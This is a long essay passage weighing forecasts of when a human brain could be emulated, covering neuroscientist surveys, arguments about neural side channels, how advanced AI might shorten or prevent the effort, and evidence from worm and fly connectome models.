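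A more serious problem is that the dates conflict with the respondents' own estimate of whether emulation is possible. At least half the respondents were 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by about 2200, yet the median respondent gave only a 62% chance that one could be made even in theory, given a complete map of a brain and recordings from its cells. Anyone 90% sure that an emulation will exist should be at least as sure that one is possible, so the median should have been 90% or more.

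Some respondents probably had a looser kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates, and several complained in their comments that the term was ambiguous. Others may have answered as though emulation were possible and the only question was when, even though the form offered "Never". Suppose all the dates assumed that emulation is possible, and the chance of that is 62%. The overall chance of emulation would then be about 31% by 2125 and 56% by 2200, with a median around 2180. This is only an illustration, because it mixes medians from different questions, but the survey's true median could be half a century later than the headline date.

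The survey's age, however, is a reason to expect an earlier date. Respondents answered before the 2025 report that Schons led and before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't report how much help respondents expected from AI. A neuroscientist who assumed people would do all the work at the pace of 2024 might well choose an earlier year now.

### Why copying might require understanding

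The survey gives dates without reasons. The best argument for a long delay comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work. He set it out in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) and has developed it since. He argues against the optimists' central hope, that a list of the brain's parts and their local rules can replace a theory. His argument goes roughly as follows.

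1. Evolution, unlike a human engineer, doesn't give each part one job and shield it from its neighbours. It uses any physical effect that happens to help.
2. Neurons therefore probably influence one another in many ways besides their main one of receiving signals and firing. Byrnes calls these extra routes side channels and guesses that a neuron has dozens.
3. Some side channels affect behaviour, so a copy that leaves them out will behave wrongly.
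4. Builders who don't know what a circuit is for can't tell which missing channel is to blame. They see only that the copy is wrong.
5. Working out how real circuits do their jobs is very slow.

If all five hold, a project to copy the brain without understanding it gets stuck, and one that tries to understand it first takes a very long time.

Byrnes illustrates how untidy evolution's designs can be with an experiment that Adrian Thompson described in 1996. Thompson used a process like natural selection to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit used just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for what it did. It ran differently on supposedly identical chips, and some of its transistors weren't acting as on-off switches. Parts of it apparently affected each other through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. An engineer who copied only the wiring diagram would have built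 a circuit that didn't work.

Byrnes's example of slow progress is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have long known its wiring and have spent decades on recordings, cell biology and computer models, without fully explaining how the rhythm arises. The same neuron can also behave very differently in different animals. That complicates any plan to build a generic emulation by pooling data from many individuals, because a neuron with average properties might not work in anybody's brain. Byrnes takes the case from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he hasn't checked the underlying studies.

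Some side channels are also very slow. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes. Researchers have found chemical changes in neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, some fading after about three hours and others after about eight. These changes may be how the brain connects the taste to the sickness. A laboratory that tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss the changes, and its measurements might make no sense.

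### How much theory a copy really needs

The claim that side channels matter to behaviour is the most doubtful step, and Byrnes presents it as an intuition. Thompson's circuit was fragile, as one would expect after evolving on one chip. Brains have to work despite fevers, injuries, ageing and differences in how each one grows, so evolution had good reason not to rely on delicate effects. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient still wakes with their long-term memories, so most of the brain's moment-to-moment activity can't have been essential to storing them.

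A more specific reply comes from a researcher known as davidad, who has proposed a crash programme to emulate a human before 2040. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Sandberg and others, he argues that the speed of thought rules out most side channels. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly. Chemicals drift too slowly to carry such signals farther than the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other fast signals must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. Fast thinking must therefore depend on membranes and synapses, so an emulator can ignore the machinery deep inside the cell.

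This is a good argument about the next few seconds of a brain's activity, but it doesn't cover the next few hours. One commenter on the discussion objected that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes of thinking, which may require synapses to change. The participants themselves suggested that an emulation without the rules for such changes might resemble H.M., a patient who couldn't form new memories. An emulation needs at least some of the slow processes that davidad's argument excludes if it is to learn as people do.

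Even for fast thinking, davidad's list of what to measure is long. He expects that dozens of kinds of membrane protein affect how neurons process information. Wiring maps leave these proteins out, and although he is one of the most hopeful people in the field, he put the chance that they would be an obstacle to his own plan at about 70%. He put the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30%.

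Whether copying a brain takes less work than understanding it depends on how many kinds of parts it has. If the brain builds thousands of different circuits from a few kinds of neuron, measuring the neurons is much quicker than explaining the circuits. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, which software could recognise by shape. Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many strange parts as circuits, in which case copying and understanding would take similar effort. Davidad doubts Seung's hypothesis because the receptors at a synapse change as a person learns, so two cells of the same type can behave differently.

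Optimists can also suggest filling the remaining gaps with machine learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), a post that opposes the research on safety grounds, raises a good objection. Finding some rule that makes a model perform well is much easier than finding the rule that human neurons follow. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drift into something else. In the field's terms, such a model would be a simulation rather than an emulation wherever learned rules replace the real ones.

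In a comment under that post, Byrnes calls emulation without understanding "totally impractical". He gives the example of the 1972 video game *Pong*. He says the fastest modern computer can't run the game at its proper speed if it has to simulate every transistor in the machine, but any programmer who knows the rules can write a version that runs on practically anything. He has a point about the computing power required, though the first emulation could run slowly and still count.

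Byrnes's argument lengthens the timeline, but it doesn't establish by how much. He notes that many neuroscientists think understanding the human brain will take centuries, and he agrees if they mean explaining how every calculation works. But emulation requires only enough theory to notice and fix the copy's errors. Nobody knows whether developing that theory would take a few extra years per brain region or most of those centuries. The worm is the obvious place to find out. Byrnes would predict the lack of a working worm emulation, but one would also expect it from a small, poorly funded field.

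### Eth's 3%

In 2014, Daniel Eth and two colleagues judged that a human emulation was the most likely outcome by 2063. Eth now recommends Byrnes's essay as a good account of why emulation may be hard. In comments on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, he writes that he used to be much more optimistic about emulation arriving before AGI. He now gives that about a 3% chance, and about a 1% chance that it arrives both before AGI and by 2053.

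Eth's first reason is that neurons probably have many side channels that researchers would struggle to identify. The second is that researchers must check that each part of their brain model works properly, and what they learn in doing so would help others build an AI along similar lines. Emulation could come first only if nobody used that knowledge to build such an AI in the meantime. Byrnes makes the same point in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He expects emulation researchers to understand the brain's learning methods long before they can copy a whole brain, and he expects somebody to use those methods in an AI.

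The 3% is mainly a forecast of the order in which two technologies arrive, so it would be a mistake to quote it as evidence for a distant date. Someone who expects AGI in 2032, and a human emulation in 2045 because AGI did the neuroscience, can agree completely with Eth. So can someone who thinks both are centuries away, as long as they expect AGI first.

Eth also tentatively put the chance of AGI by 2053 at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of no AGI by then. He divided his 1% by that 40% to get a chance of about 2.5% that a human emulation would exist by 2053 if AGI did not. So he thinks that people working without AGI's help would almost certainly fail to emulate a human brain by mid-century, which is when Schons hopes to succeed. The market price was 38%, but so little money had changed hands that it doesn't mean much.

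### Could the answer be "never"?

In the 2024 survey, only 10.3% of the neuroscientists thought that a human brain emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever happening. People who say it will never happen have different reasons, which need separate replies.

Gizmodo's *You Might Never Upload Your Brain Into a Computer* quotes the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis telling a scientific meeting in Boston that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." He argues that the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. He compares the brain to the stock market, where nobody can compute whether prices will rise or fall.

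But an unpredictable process can still be computable. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, yet meteorologists' computers can simulate realistic weather for as long as they run. An emulation likewise only has to behave as the person might. Most supporters of emulation assume that a computer can simulate any physical process, a version of the Church-Turing thesis. Nicolelis would be right if the brain depended on a process that no computer can simulate, but he doesn't name one in the remarks that Gizmodo quotes.

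His point about interactions still has some force as a claim about detail. If the brain, like turbulent water, lacks scale separation, a sufficiently detailed model may be too big to run, in which case emulation would never happen even though it would be computable.

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes a more careful argument that a mind depends on more than the brain's wiring. Emulation appeals to people, he writes, because it seems to let them skip the hard part and get a mind by copying the wiring. But wiring maps omit serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons work, sometimes switching whole circuits on or off. In the worm, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or delusional, probably without changing the wiring.

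Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is that the mind depends on the organisation of something smaller than neurons, possibly much smaller. People could still copy it in principle, but they would need far more data, and if they had to copy it molecule by molecule, the project would be hopeless for a very long time. The other is that consciousness depends on living tissue itself, as the philosopher Ned Block argues. A computer could then copy every relationship in the brain and feel nothing. Mandelbaum considers Block's theory one of the few serious ones left, but doesn't claim that it is right. Its popular rivals, which define consciousness by what a mental state does, are the ones that Mandelbaum says suit emulation.

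Mandelbaum doubts that an emulation that feels nothing would be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might want nothing. Many philosophers hold that a being without desires can't have beliefs either. The copy would then be a giant calculator that nobody understood or knew how to motivate.

Mandelbaum has shown that a wiring map without the brain's chemicals is not enough for emulation, but serious plans don't assume that it is. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 already includes such chemicals, though this means a later date. A model might also be able to treat a chemical that spreads through a region as one changing quantity, without following each molecule.

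A desire can affect what somebody does only by changing which neurons fire, since neurons drive the muscles. A model that gets the firing right therefore includes the effect of the desire, whether or not the machine feels anything. A copy that does nothing has got the firing wrong and fails an ordinary behavioural test. Block's theory could still mean that nobody survives by being uploaded, which would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't stop a forecast about behaviour from coming true. Mandelbaum concludes that uploading is much further off than its promoters think, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

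Most of the other obstacles on Gizmodo's list, such as the puzzle of why physical processes feel like anything, also concern consciousness. One is the moral objection that developers would have to run early and probably faulty copies of animals, and later of people, that might suffer in ways nobody could detect. A society might decide to stop for that reason, a possibility that forecasts based on technical trends don't account for.

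### Possible, but not soon

When MIT's McGovern Institute asked six of its researchers in 2026 about uploading consciousness, none of them ruled it out. Ila Fiete, who studies how circuits compute, thought it could be possible. She pointed to early work that combines wiring maps with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do, and said the challenge would be to extend this to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits are for. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student, thought emulation might become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine with present knowledge, but added "never say never". Caitlin Lienkaemper accepted that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but was still sceptical, partly because no theory of consciousness is good enough to make a test for it trustworthy.

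Davy Deng, who is trying to build digital models of small nervous systems, said that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. This difference in attitude may explain some of the spread in published dates. Forecasts tend to come from people who chose to work on the problem or bet on it, and skeptics like those Deng met in Boston rarely publish one.

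None of the six gave a date for a human emulation, but the institute's article says researchers expect a complete wiring map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, which would be between 2036 and 2041. Schons hopes for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, so this estimate would leave him at most a few years, and possibly none, to turn the map into a working emulation.

In Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, says he fully expects mind uploading to work one day. He would be "shocked" to see it succeed within 100 years but thinks it might in 200. He thinks a complete map of the human brain may be only a few decades away, but that it won't accomplish much by itself, because every neuron keeps adjusting how it works. Knowing how the brain computes would provide a shortcut, just as it's easier to build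 a car if one knows how cars work than to scan one and copy it blindly, but he says science is very far from that knowledge. If "shocked" means he gives uploading a few per cent chance by 2125, he is far more pessimistic than the median neuroscientist, who puts the chance at 50%.

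## The case that advanced AI will set the date

In both Sandberg's model and Schons's timeline, people do the research, with AI as at most a useful tool. Some forecasters doubt that this will last. If AI that can do most research arrives within years or decades, it could take over the work on emulation too. The date of the first human emulation would then depend mainly on when that AI arrived, and little on whether researchers on their own would have needed until the 2040s or until 2125.

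The view fits in one line:

T(emulation) = min(T(unaided), T(AGI) + L)

T(unaided) is the year in which people would finish without AGI, and L is the lag between AGI and the first human emulation. This formula takes the earlier of T(unaided) and the year AGI arrives plus L, because either route is enough, whereas Sandberg's takes the latest of several dates because an emulation needs every component. If AGI arrives in 2032 and the lag is two years, the emulation arrives in 2034 under both Schons's forecast and the neuroscientists'. If AGI arrives only in 2060, with the same lag, Schons's late 2040s date stands and the neuroscientists' date moves from 2125 to 2062. So for anyone who expects AGI soon, the length of the lag matters far more than the disagreement between the older forecasts.

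### A lag of about a year

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a detailed estimate of the lag. The aggregator PulseAugur lists its author as djbinder. The author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing, and labels the appendices, which hold most of the arithmetic, as Claude's work.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The memo then asks how long an emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow, and divides the work into three steps.

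| Step | Estimate | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with the real animal | 2 to 4 months | Each mistake means another round of scanning and testing |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2 to 4 months | The tissue needs several weeks of chemical preparation |

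The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder estimates about six months at best, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, and says it could easily take more than a year. The memo's summary gives a more cautious estimate of "several years after AGI". The listed steps don't account for that much time, but repeated failures could, or a trial on monkeys, which djbinder thinks a careful project might want.

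The estimate also starts from superintelligence, well beyond AGI. It assumes this system would make the software work essentially free and design experiments far better than people can. An AI that merely matched good scientists would take longer, so a forecaster who counts from AGI has to add the time between AGI and superintelligence.

djbinder goes further and estimates how much the entire field could shorten the lag by working until AGI arrives. If AGI is three years away, everything researchers do in the meantime saves about two weeks. If it is 20 years away and they spend $3 billion, they save about three months. That second figure is hard to square with Schons's dates, on which researchers would have emulated a mouse by then and so finished much of the list. djbinder's answer is that Schons seems to have in mind an emulation with fixed connections, which couldn't learn, so that the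 plasticity rules would still be missing. Schons does count plasticity among the components an emulation needs. If he gets it into his mouse, two decades of ordinary research would save a good deal more than three months.

### Why the laboratory work resists hurrying

Some of the work goes faster with more machines. Four times as many microscopes can image a brain in about a quarter of the time. But more incubators only grow more batches of neurons at once, and each batch still takes one to three months.

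This matters most for the plasticity rules. In the experiments djbinder describes, researchers grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, wait a set time, then fix them chemically and read out their molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so each neuron yields one snapshot. An AI could choose these experiments very well, but it would still have to wait for one batch to grow before using the results to plan the next. The low estimate of three to six months allows for two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them. Three or four batches would take six to twelve months.

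The three steps also have to happen roughly in order, because scanning destroys the brain. If a team later finds that it didn't stain for an important protein, it can't scan that brain again. So it would want to succeed with a mouse first, and it would learn little from a failed mouse emulation unless it already had plausible rules for how neurons change.

An AI might get round these waits in two ways. It could simulate the molecules of a synapse instead of growing one. djbinder estimates that this now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a real experiment, but better algorithms could make simulation cheaper, while little can shorten the time a neuron takes to mature. Even then, the memo allows for at least one real batch as a check. The AI could also invent a better scanner, such as the probes that Eth once thought necessary. djbinder doubts that any method could get so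 much information from a living brain without damaging it, but admits to not having thought very hard about exotic options like nanobots. If a superintelligence did invent such a device, it could scan a brain without destroying it, which would remove the main reason for doing the steps in order.

Other assumptions in the memo look too generous. Scanning a human brain in three months would take roughly 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. djbinder assumes that factories can build them while the neurons are growing, but *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the 2023 discussion, ranks manufacturing and maintaining a fleet of microscopes as the hardest part of the project to automate. The timetable also leaves no time to find out whether a human emulation stays sane. djbinder thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed,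 so watching one through a simulated year would take at least ten weeks.

### Do faster steps make a faster project?

Schons expects AI to bring "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline of dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of the slowest steps, and much of the skill is practical knowledge that takes years at the bench to acquire. New findings could also add steps. For example, researchers might learn that they need to label hundreds of different molecules to predict what a neuron does. Schons wrote this before the memo appeared, and djbinder, who quotes the passage, basically agrees with it as a forecast for the years before AGI.

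The disagreement is about what happens afterwards. If Schons's late 2040s means 2048, his date is 22 years away. Suppose that AI finishes part of that work instantly and the rest continues at its present pace. If AI finishes half of the schedule, 11 years remain. If it finishes four fifths, a little over four years remain, and if it finishes 95%, about 13 months remain. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.) So djbinder's lag of about a year implies that about 95% of Schons's schedule consists of thinking, programming, and waiting for money or equipment. That may be right, since Schons himself blames much of the slowness on scattered laboratories and small budgets, which a rich and determined AI project wouldn't have. But someone who thinks that a fifth of the schedule is laboratory time that AI can't shorten should expect a lag of four or five years.

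Failures also cause delays. If a project has 30 steps in a row and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that they all do is about 21%. The memo's six-month figure depends on a similar run of first-time successes.

Neuroscience already has one example of AI removing a bottleneck. By Schons's account, PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program that Google released in 2025, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The 2023 estimate that had discouraged him put proofreading for one mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion and imaging at $200 million to $300 million. An 80-fold cut would bring proofreading down to about $90 million to $260 million, roughly level with imaging. Even perfect tracing software could then cut the remaining cost by at most about half. PATHFINDER also does not help record living neurons.

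AI had been speeding up the analysis of brain images since about 2017, and the participants in the 2023 discussion expected it to speed up other steps in a fairly predictable order. They thought turning wiring maps into working models would come next, followed by getting more data out of each image and then engineering the microscopes. They expected the main limits to be building things, running experiments and working out what a model is missing.

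Sandberg's idea for a "neural pretty printer" shows how much software might do. Researchers would take an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation, convert it into something that looks like biological tissue, produce fake scans of it, and try to recover the calculation from those scans. An AI could repeat this millions of times without using a microscope. The exercise would expose mistakes in reading scans, but not biological processes that nobody had put into the fake tissue. One participant worried about a related failure, in which researchers adjust parameters until a bad model fits the data well. AI that is very good at fitting models could make that failure more common.

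### How good AI is at research in late 2026

The argument depends on AI that can do most research, and the evidence on how close that is is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, charts the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts, some extrapolated from this chart, have AI completing tasks by 2027 that would take a person years. The chart is based on benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

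Ordinary research work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own AI research, its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, then, the agents had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person about three hours, far short of tasks that take years. Naam argues from such company data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a point about current ability. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so the gap is a poor reason to expect AGI to be decades away.

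METR has also studied AI's effect on a whole company, Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed some 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the result as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year, if one simply extends the trend.

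Doubling the speed of the whole emulation field from now on would help, but it would only bring Schons's date forward from 2048 to 2037. Anthropic is also close to a best case for such a speedup, since it builds the models and does its research on computers. None of these measurements involve animals, microscopes or cell cultures.

Another test bears more directly on the step that the 2023 discussion called working out what is missing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a study that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents ran the experiments but had poor judgement about them. They dropped promising directions within a day because of low-quality data, and when their own reviews turned up a problem,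 they added caveats instead of trying something else. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

An agent that gives up on an idea after one bad dataset would do badly at emulation, because a wrong model and a wrong measurement can look the same. This weakness may not last, since other research skills have improved quickly. A forecaster should therefore treat it as evidence about agents in 2026 rather than about the system djbinder has in mind.

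### What forecasters expect to come first

Few people who have published a view expect emulation to arrive before AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave mind uploading a 1% chance of happening before AGI, and gave emulation the same chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Eth's estimate of 3% is close to both.

Metaculus's median date for a full human emulation was 2073. Anyone who accepts that date and expects AGI in the early 2030s must believe either that emulation will lag AGI by about 40 years or that it is fairly likely never to happen. djbinder's chain would put emulation in the 2030s. Different groups of people answered the AGI and emulation questions, so the forecasters are not necessarily contradicting themselves, but anyone who combines an early AGI date with a late emulation date needs to explain the decades in between.

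*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, a broader class than brain emulations. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 27.5% chance that the first one would exist before AGI. One large group of answers was near zero and another was near 50%. Some respondents in effect thought that AGI was close and brain emulation was not, and at least one added that emulation could come first only if countries agreed to halt work on AGI.

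The respondents also estimated which kind of system would be the first digital mind. Their median answers were:

| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, including emulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | | 20% |

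Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely of the three to be conscious, but expected machine learning to produce a conscious system first because it receives much more money and effort. Several also expected AI to speed up emulation once it was capable enough, and some predicted that technological progress would be compressed into the next ten years or so.

The 15% shows that respondents didn't expect emulation to arrive first, but it isn't the chance that a human brain will be emulated. If a language model became conscious in 2035 and somebody emulated a human brain in 2036, the emulation would count towards the 50%. An emulation that behaved perfectly but felt nothing wouldn't count at all.

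Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and warn that they probably attracted people who find digital minds especially plausible or important. Their list of participants has no separate category for neuroscientists, who would know most about the laboratory steps. The seven professional forecasters in the sample were much more doubtful than the rest. Their median chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 15%, against 50% for the AI researchers and policy experts. Seven people is too few to prove much, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if enthusiasm for the subject raised the other answers.

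### How AI could delay emulation or prevent it

AI could also remove the reasons for building an emulation. djbinder estimates that running one person would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of that person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. AI systems would do the same work for far less than either. On these figures, nobody would build emulations for their labour, which had been one of the main reasons to expect a large industry to want them.

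This argument is stronger against a world full of emulations than against the first one. Running an emulation for a thousand hours would cost $40 million, which is little compared with the $10 billion djbinder allows for equipment. Somebody might pay for that out of scientific curiosity or because they hoped to survive death, and a world made rich by AI would have more such people. But respondents in the digital-minds survey thought that funders were already turning from large brain simulations towards AI that makes money.

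Fear of AI gives some people another reason not to pursue brain emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a research programme is much more likely to get part of the way than to finish, and that anything between 5% and 95% of a solution would be bad because AI developers could use it first, as Byrnes and Eth also expect. djbinder thinks this worry is exaggerated. In a rough calculation, djbinder estimates that neuroscience supplies about 3% of AI progress and that a $100 million emulation programme would be about 7% of the relevant neuroscience, so the programme would bring AGI forward by something like a day. Both arguments could be right, since an average contribution of 3% doesn't rule out one discovery that matters a great deal. Funders who take the risk seriously might still decline to fund emulation.

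The most drastic possibility is a catastrophe, such as human extinction or people losing control of AI. Caviola and Saad's respondents named this barrier to digital minds far more often than any other. In the formula, AGI could therefore either set the date of emulation or prevent it. Suppose a forecaster relies on AGI to produce a human emulation but gives a 20% chance that AGI leads to a disaster that ends emulation research. Her overall probability of an emulation can't exceed 80%, even if the laboratory steps would take only a year.

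A ban on AGI would remove the fastest route to emulation but restore the motive for it, because emulation might become the only permitted way to get many capable digital workers or advisers. djbinder considers this the best argument for funding emulation research at all, but puts the chance at only 1%, multiplying a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety by a 10% chance that world politics would allow a ban. Under a ban, people would again do most of the research and the older forecasts would apply, though probably with much more funding than any of them assumed.

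## How much of the brain must be copied: evidence from worms, flies and mice

Optimistic forecasts mostly assume that a wiring map, plus general knowledge of each type of neuron, is nearly enough to copy a brain. Byrnes expects such a copy to fail because neurons influence one another in too many unmapped ways. Researchers can test this on small animals whose wiring they have already mapped, and so far each side has some evidence. Simple models built on the fruit fly's wiring predict some of its reflexes well, but no one has faithfully emulated the worm, whose nervous system is several hundred times smaller.

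### A complete map and no working worm

Sydney Brenner's laboratory published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, channels that pass current directly between cells. Brenner's group pieced it together from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it does not describe any single worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age.

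The map shows where signals can pass, but a model also needs the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. These are hard to guess for worm neurons. Only a few seem to fire spikes, while the rest respond with gradual changes in voltage, so a simple firing unit is the wrong model for most of them. Some neurons also release chemicals with opposite effects. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, so a modeller working from that machinery would mark the connection as inhibitory. In the living worm, however, AFD excites AIY because peptides (small chains of amino acids) also carry signals between them.

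Researchers can measure a neuron's electrical properties by placing an electrode on it, a method called patch clamping. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, they can do this for about three neurons at once. Modellers therefore have to use values from other cells or species for most of the worm's neurons.

Peptides are a further problem because many drift through the surrounding fluid and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The worm makes over 300 peptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairs of peptides and matching receptors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such data into a draft map of this "wireless" signalling and shows a dense network on top of the wired one. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included this signalling.

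Recordings of neural activity could fill some of these gaps, but they are also limited. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, mostly in the head. One of the larger collections covers about 60 freely moving worms for roughly 1,000 minutes in total, at fewer than two images a second. The worm's soft body bends as it crawls, so software easily loses track of which glowing dot is which neuron. Holding the worm still solves that but removes most of the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. The recordings and the wiring maps also come from different worms, as The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out, so nobody can check one animal's activity against its own connections.

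### Measuring what the wires do

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the map directly. They engineered worms whose neurons become active when hit by light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed the rest of the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

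For comparison, they built a model from the wiring map, taking the strength of each connection from the map and its sign from gene activity. Its predictions scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average response. When they adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections to the map, the score improved but stayed poor.

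Randi and colleagues then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release peptides and certain other chemicals normally. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, though still poorly, which suggests that signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. Some of those signals took effect in less than a second, which weakens davidad's argument that drifting chemicals are too slow to matter for fast thought. But the argument may hold up better in a large brain, because the worm is only about 50 micrometres thick and its peptides have little distance to cover.

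### What the best worm model does

Lei Ma's team at Peking University built BAAIWorm, the most complete worm model so far, in three stages and published it in December 2024.

1. They divided each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave them 14 kinds of ion channel. They checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group.
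2. They adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons rose and fell together in roughly the pattern seen in recordings of real worms.
3. They linked the network to a virtual body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The concentration of food drives the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the worm's movement changes the concentration it senses next.

The virtual worm zigzags towards food. Deleting synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches changed the network's activity and made the worm move forward less well, so its movement depends partly on the wiring.

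BAAIWorm only zigzags towards food, and it can't learn. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a network of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the rest as future work. Their definition of a whole brain requires 90% of an animal's neurons, so 136 is well short.

The second stage has a subtler weakness, which is that different sets of connections can produce the same pattern of activity. Two neurons can rise and fall together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. The team also let the fitting process choose the properties of synapses without strictly requiring them to match the known transmitters. A synapse that inhibits in the real worm may therefore excite in the model, and the virtual worm could still find its food. By the definitions used here, BAAIWorm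 lies somewhere between a simulation and an emulation.

### A deep obstacle or missing data?

The lack of a faithful worm simulation after nearly four decades could mean that copying a nervous system doesn't work, or that nobody has gathered the necessary data. Asterisk argues for the second. Researchers have been able to control worm neurons with light since 2005, but sufficiently bright activity sensors and fast enough microscopes became available only from about 2013 to 2015, by which time the first ambitious projects had stalled or ended.

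The best support for this view is *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, which describes another model restricted to the known wiring. Researchers fitted the strength of every connection to recordings of worms whose neurons had been stimulated with light, then used the model to predict the responses of worms not used in the fitting. The predictions were 92% as good as the reproducibility of the measurements allows. Scrambling the wiring made them much worse, and adding connections that aren't on the map didn't help.

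This contradicts Randi and colleagues less than it seems to. Their model mostly failed because it relied on connection strengths guessed from anatomy, and refitting it under simple assumptions didn't fix it. The later model was fitted to recordings that Randi and colleagues had already published, so it did better because of the fitting method rather than new measurements. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through several others. That result makes the map look much more useful as a list of the connections whose strengths need measuring.

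The 92% figure, however, is relative to how well real worms agree with one another, and their responses vary considerably from trial to trial. It also covers short responses to an artificial stimulus, not behaviour. Some of the fitted strengths may reflect the effects of peptides rather than wiring, since a peptide signal drifting between two neurons looks much like a wired signal that takes an indirect path between them. Such a model could predict responses correctly until hunger or stress changed the peptides.

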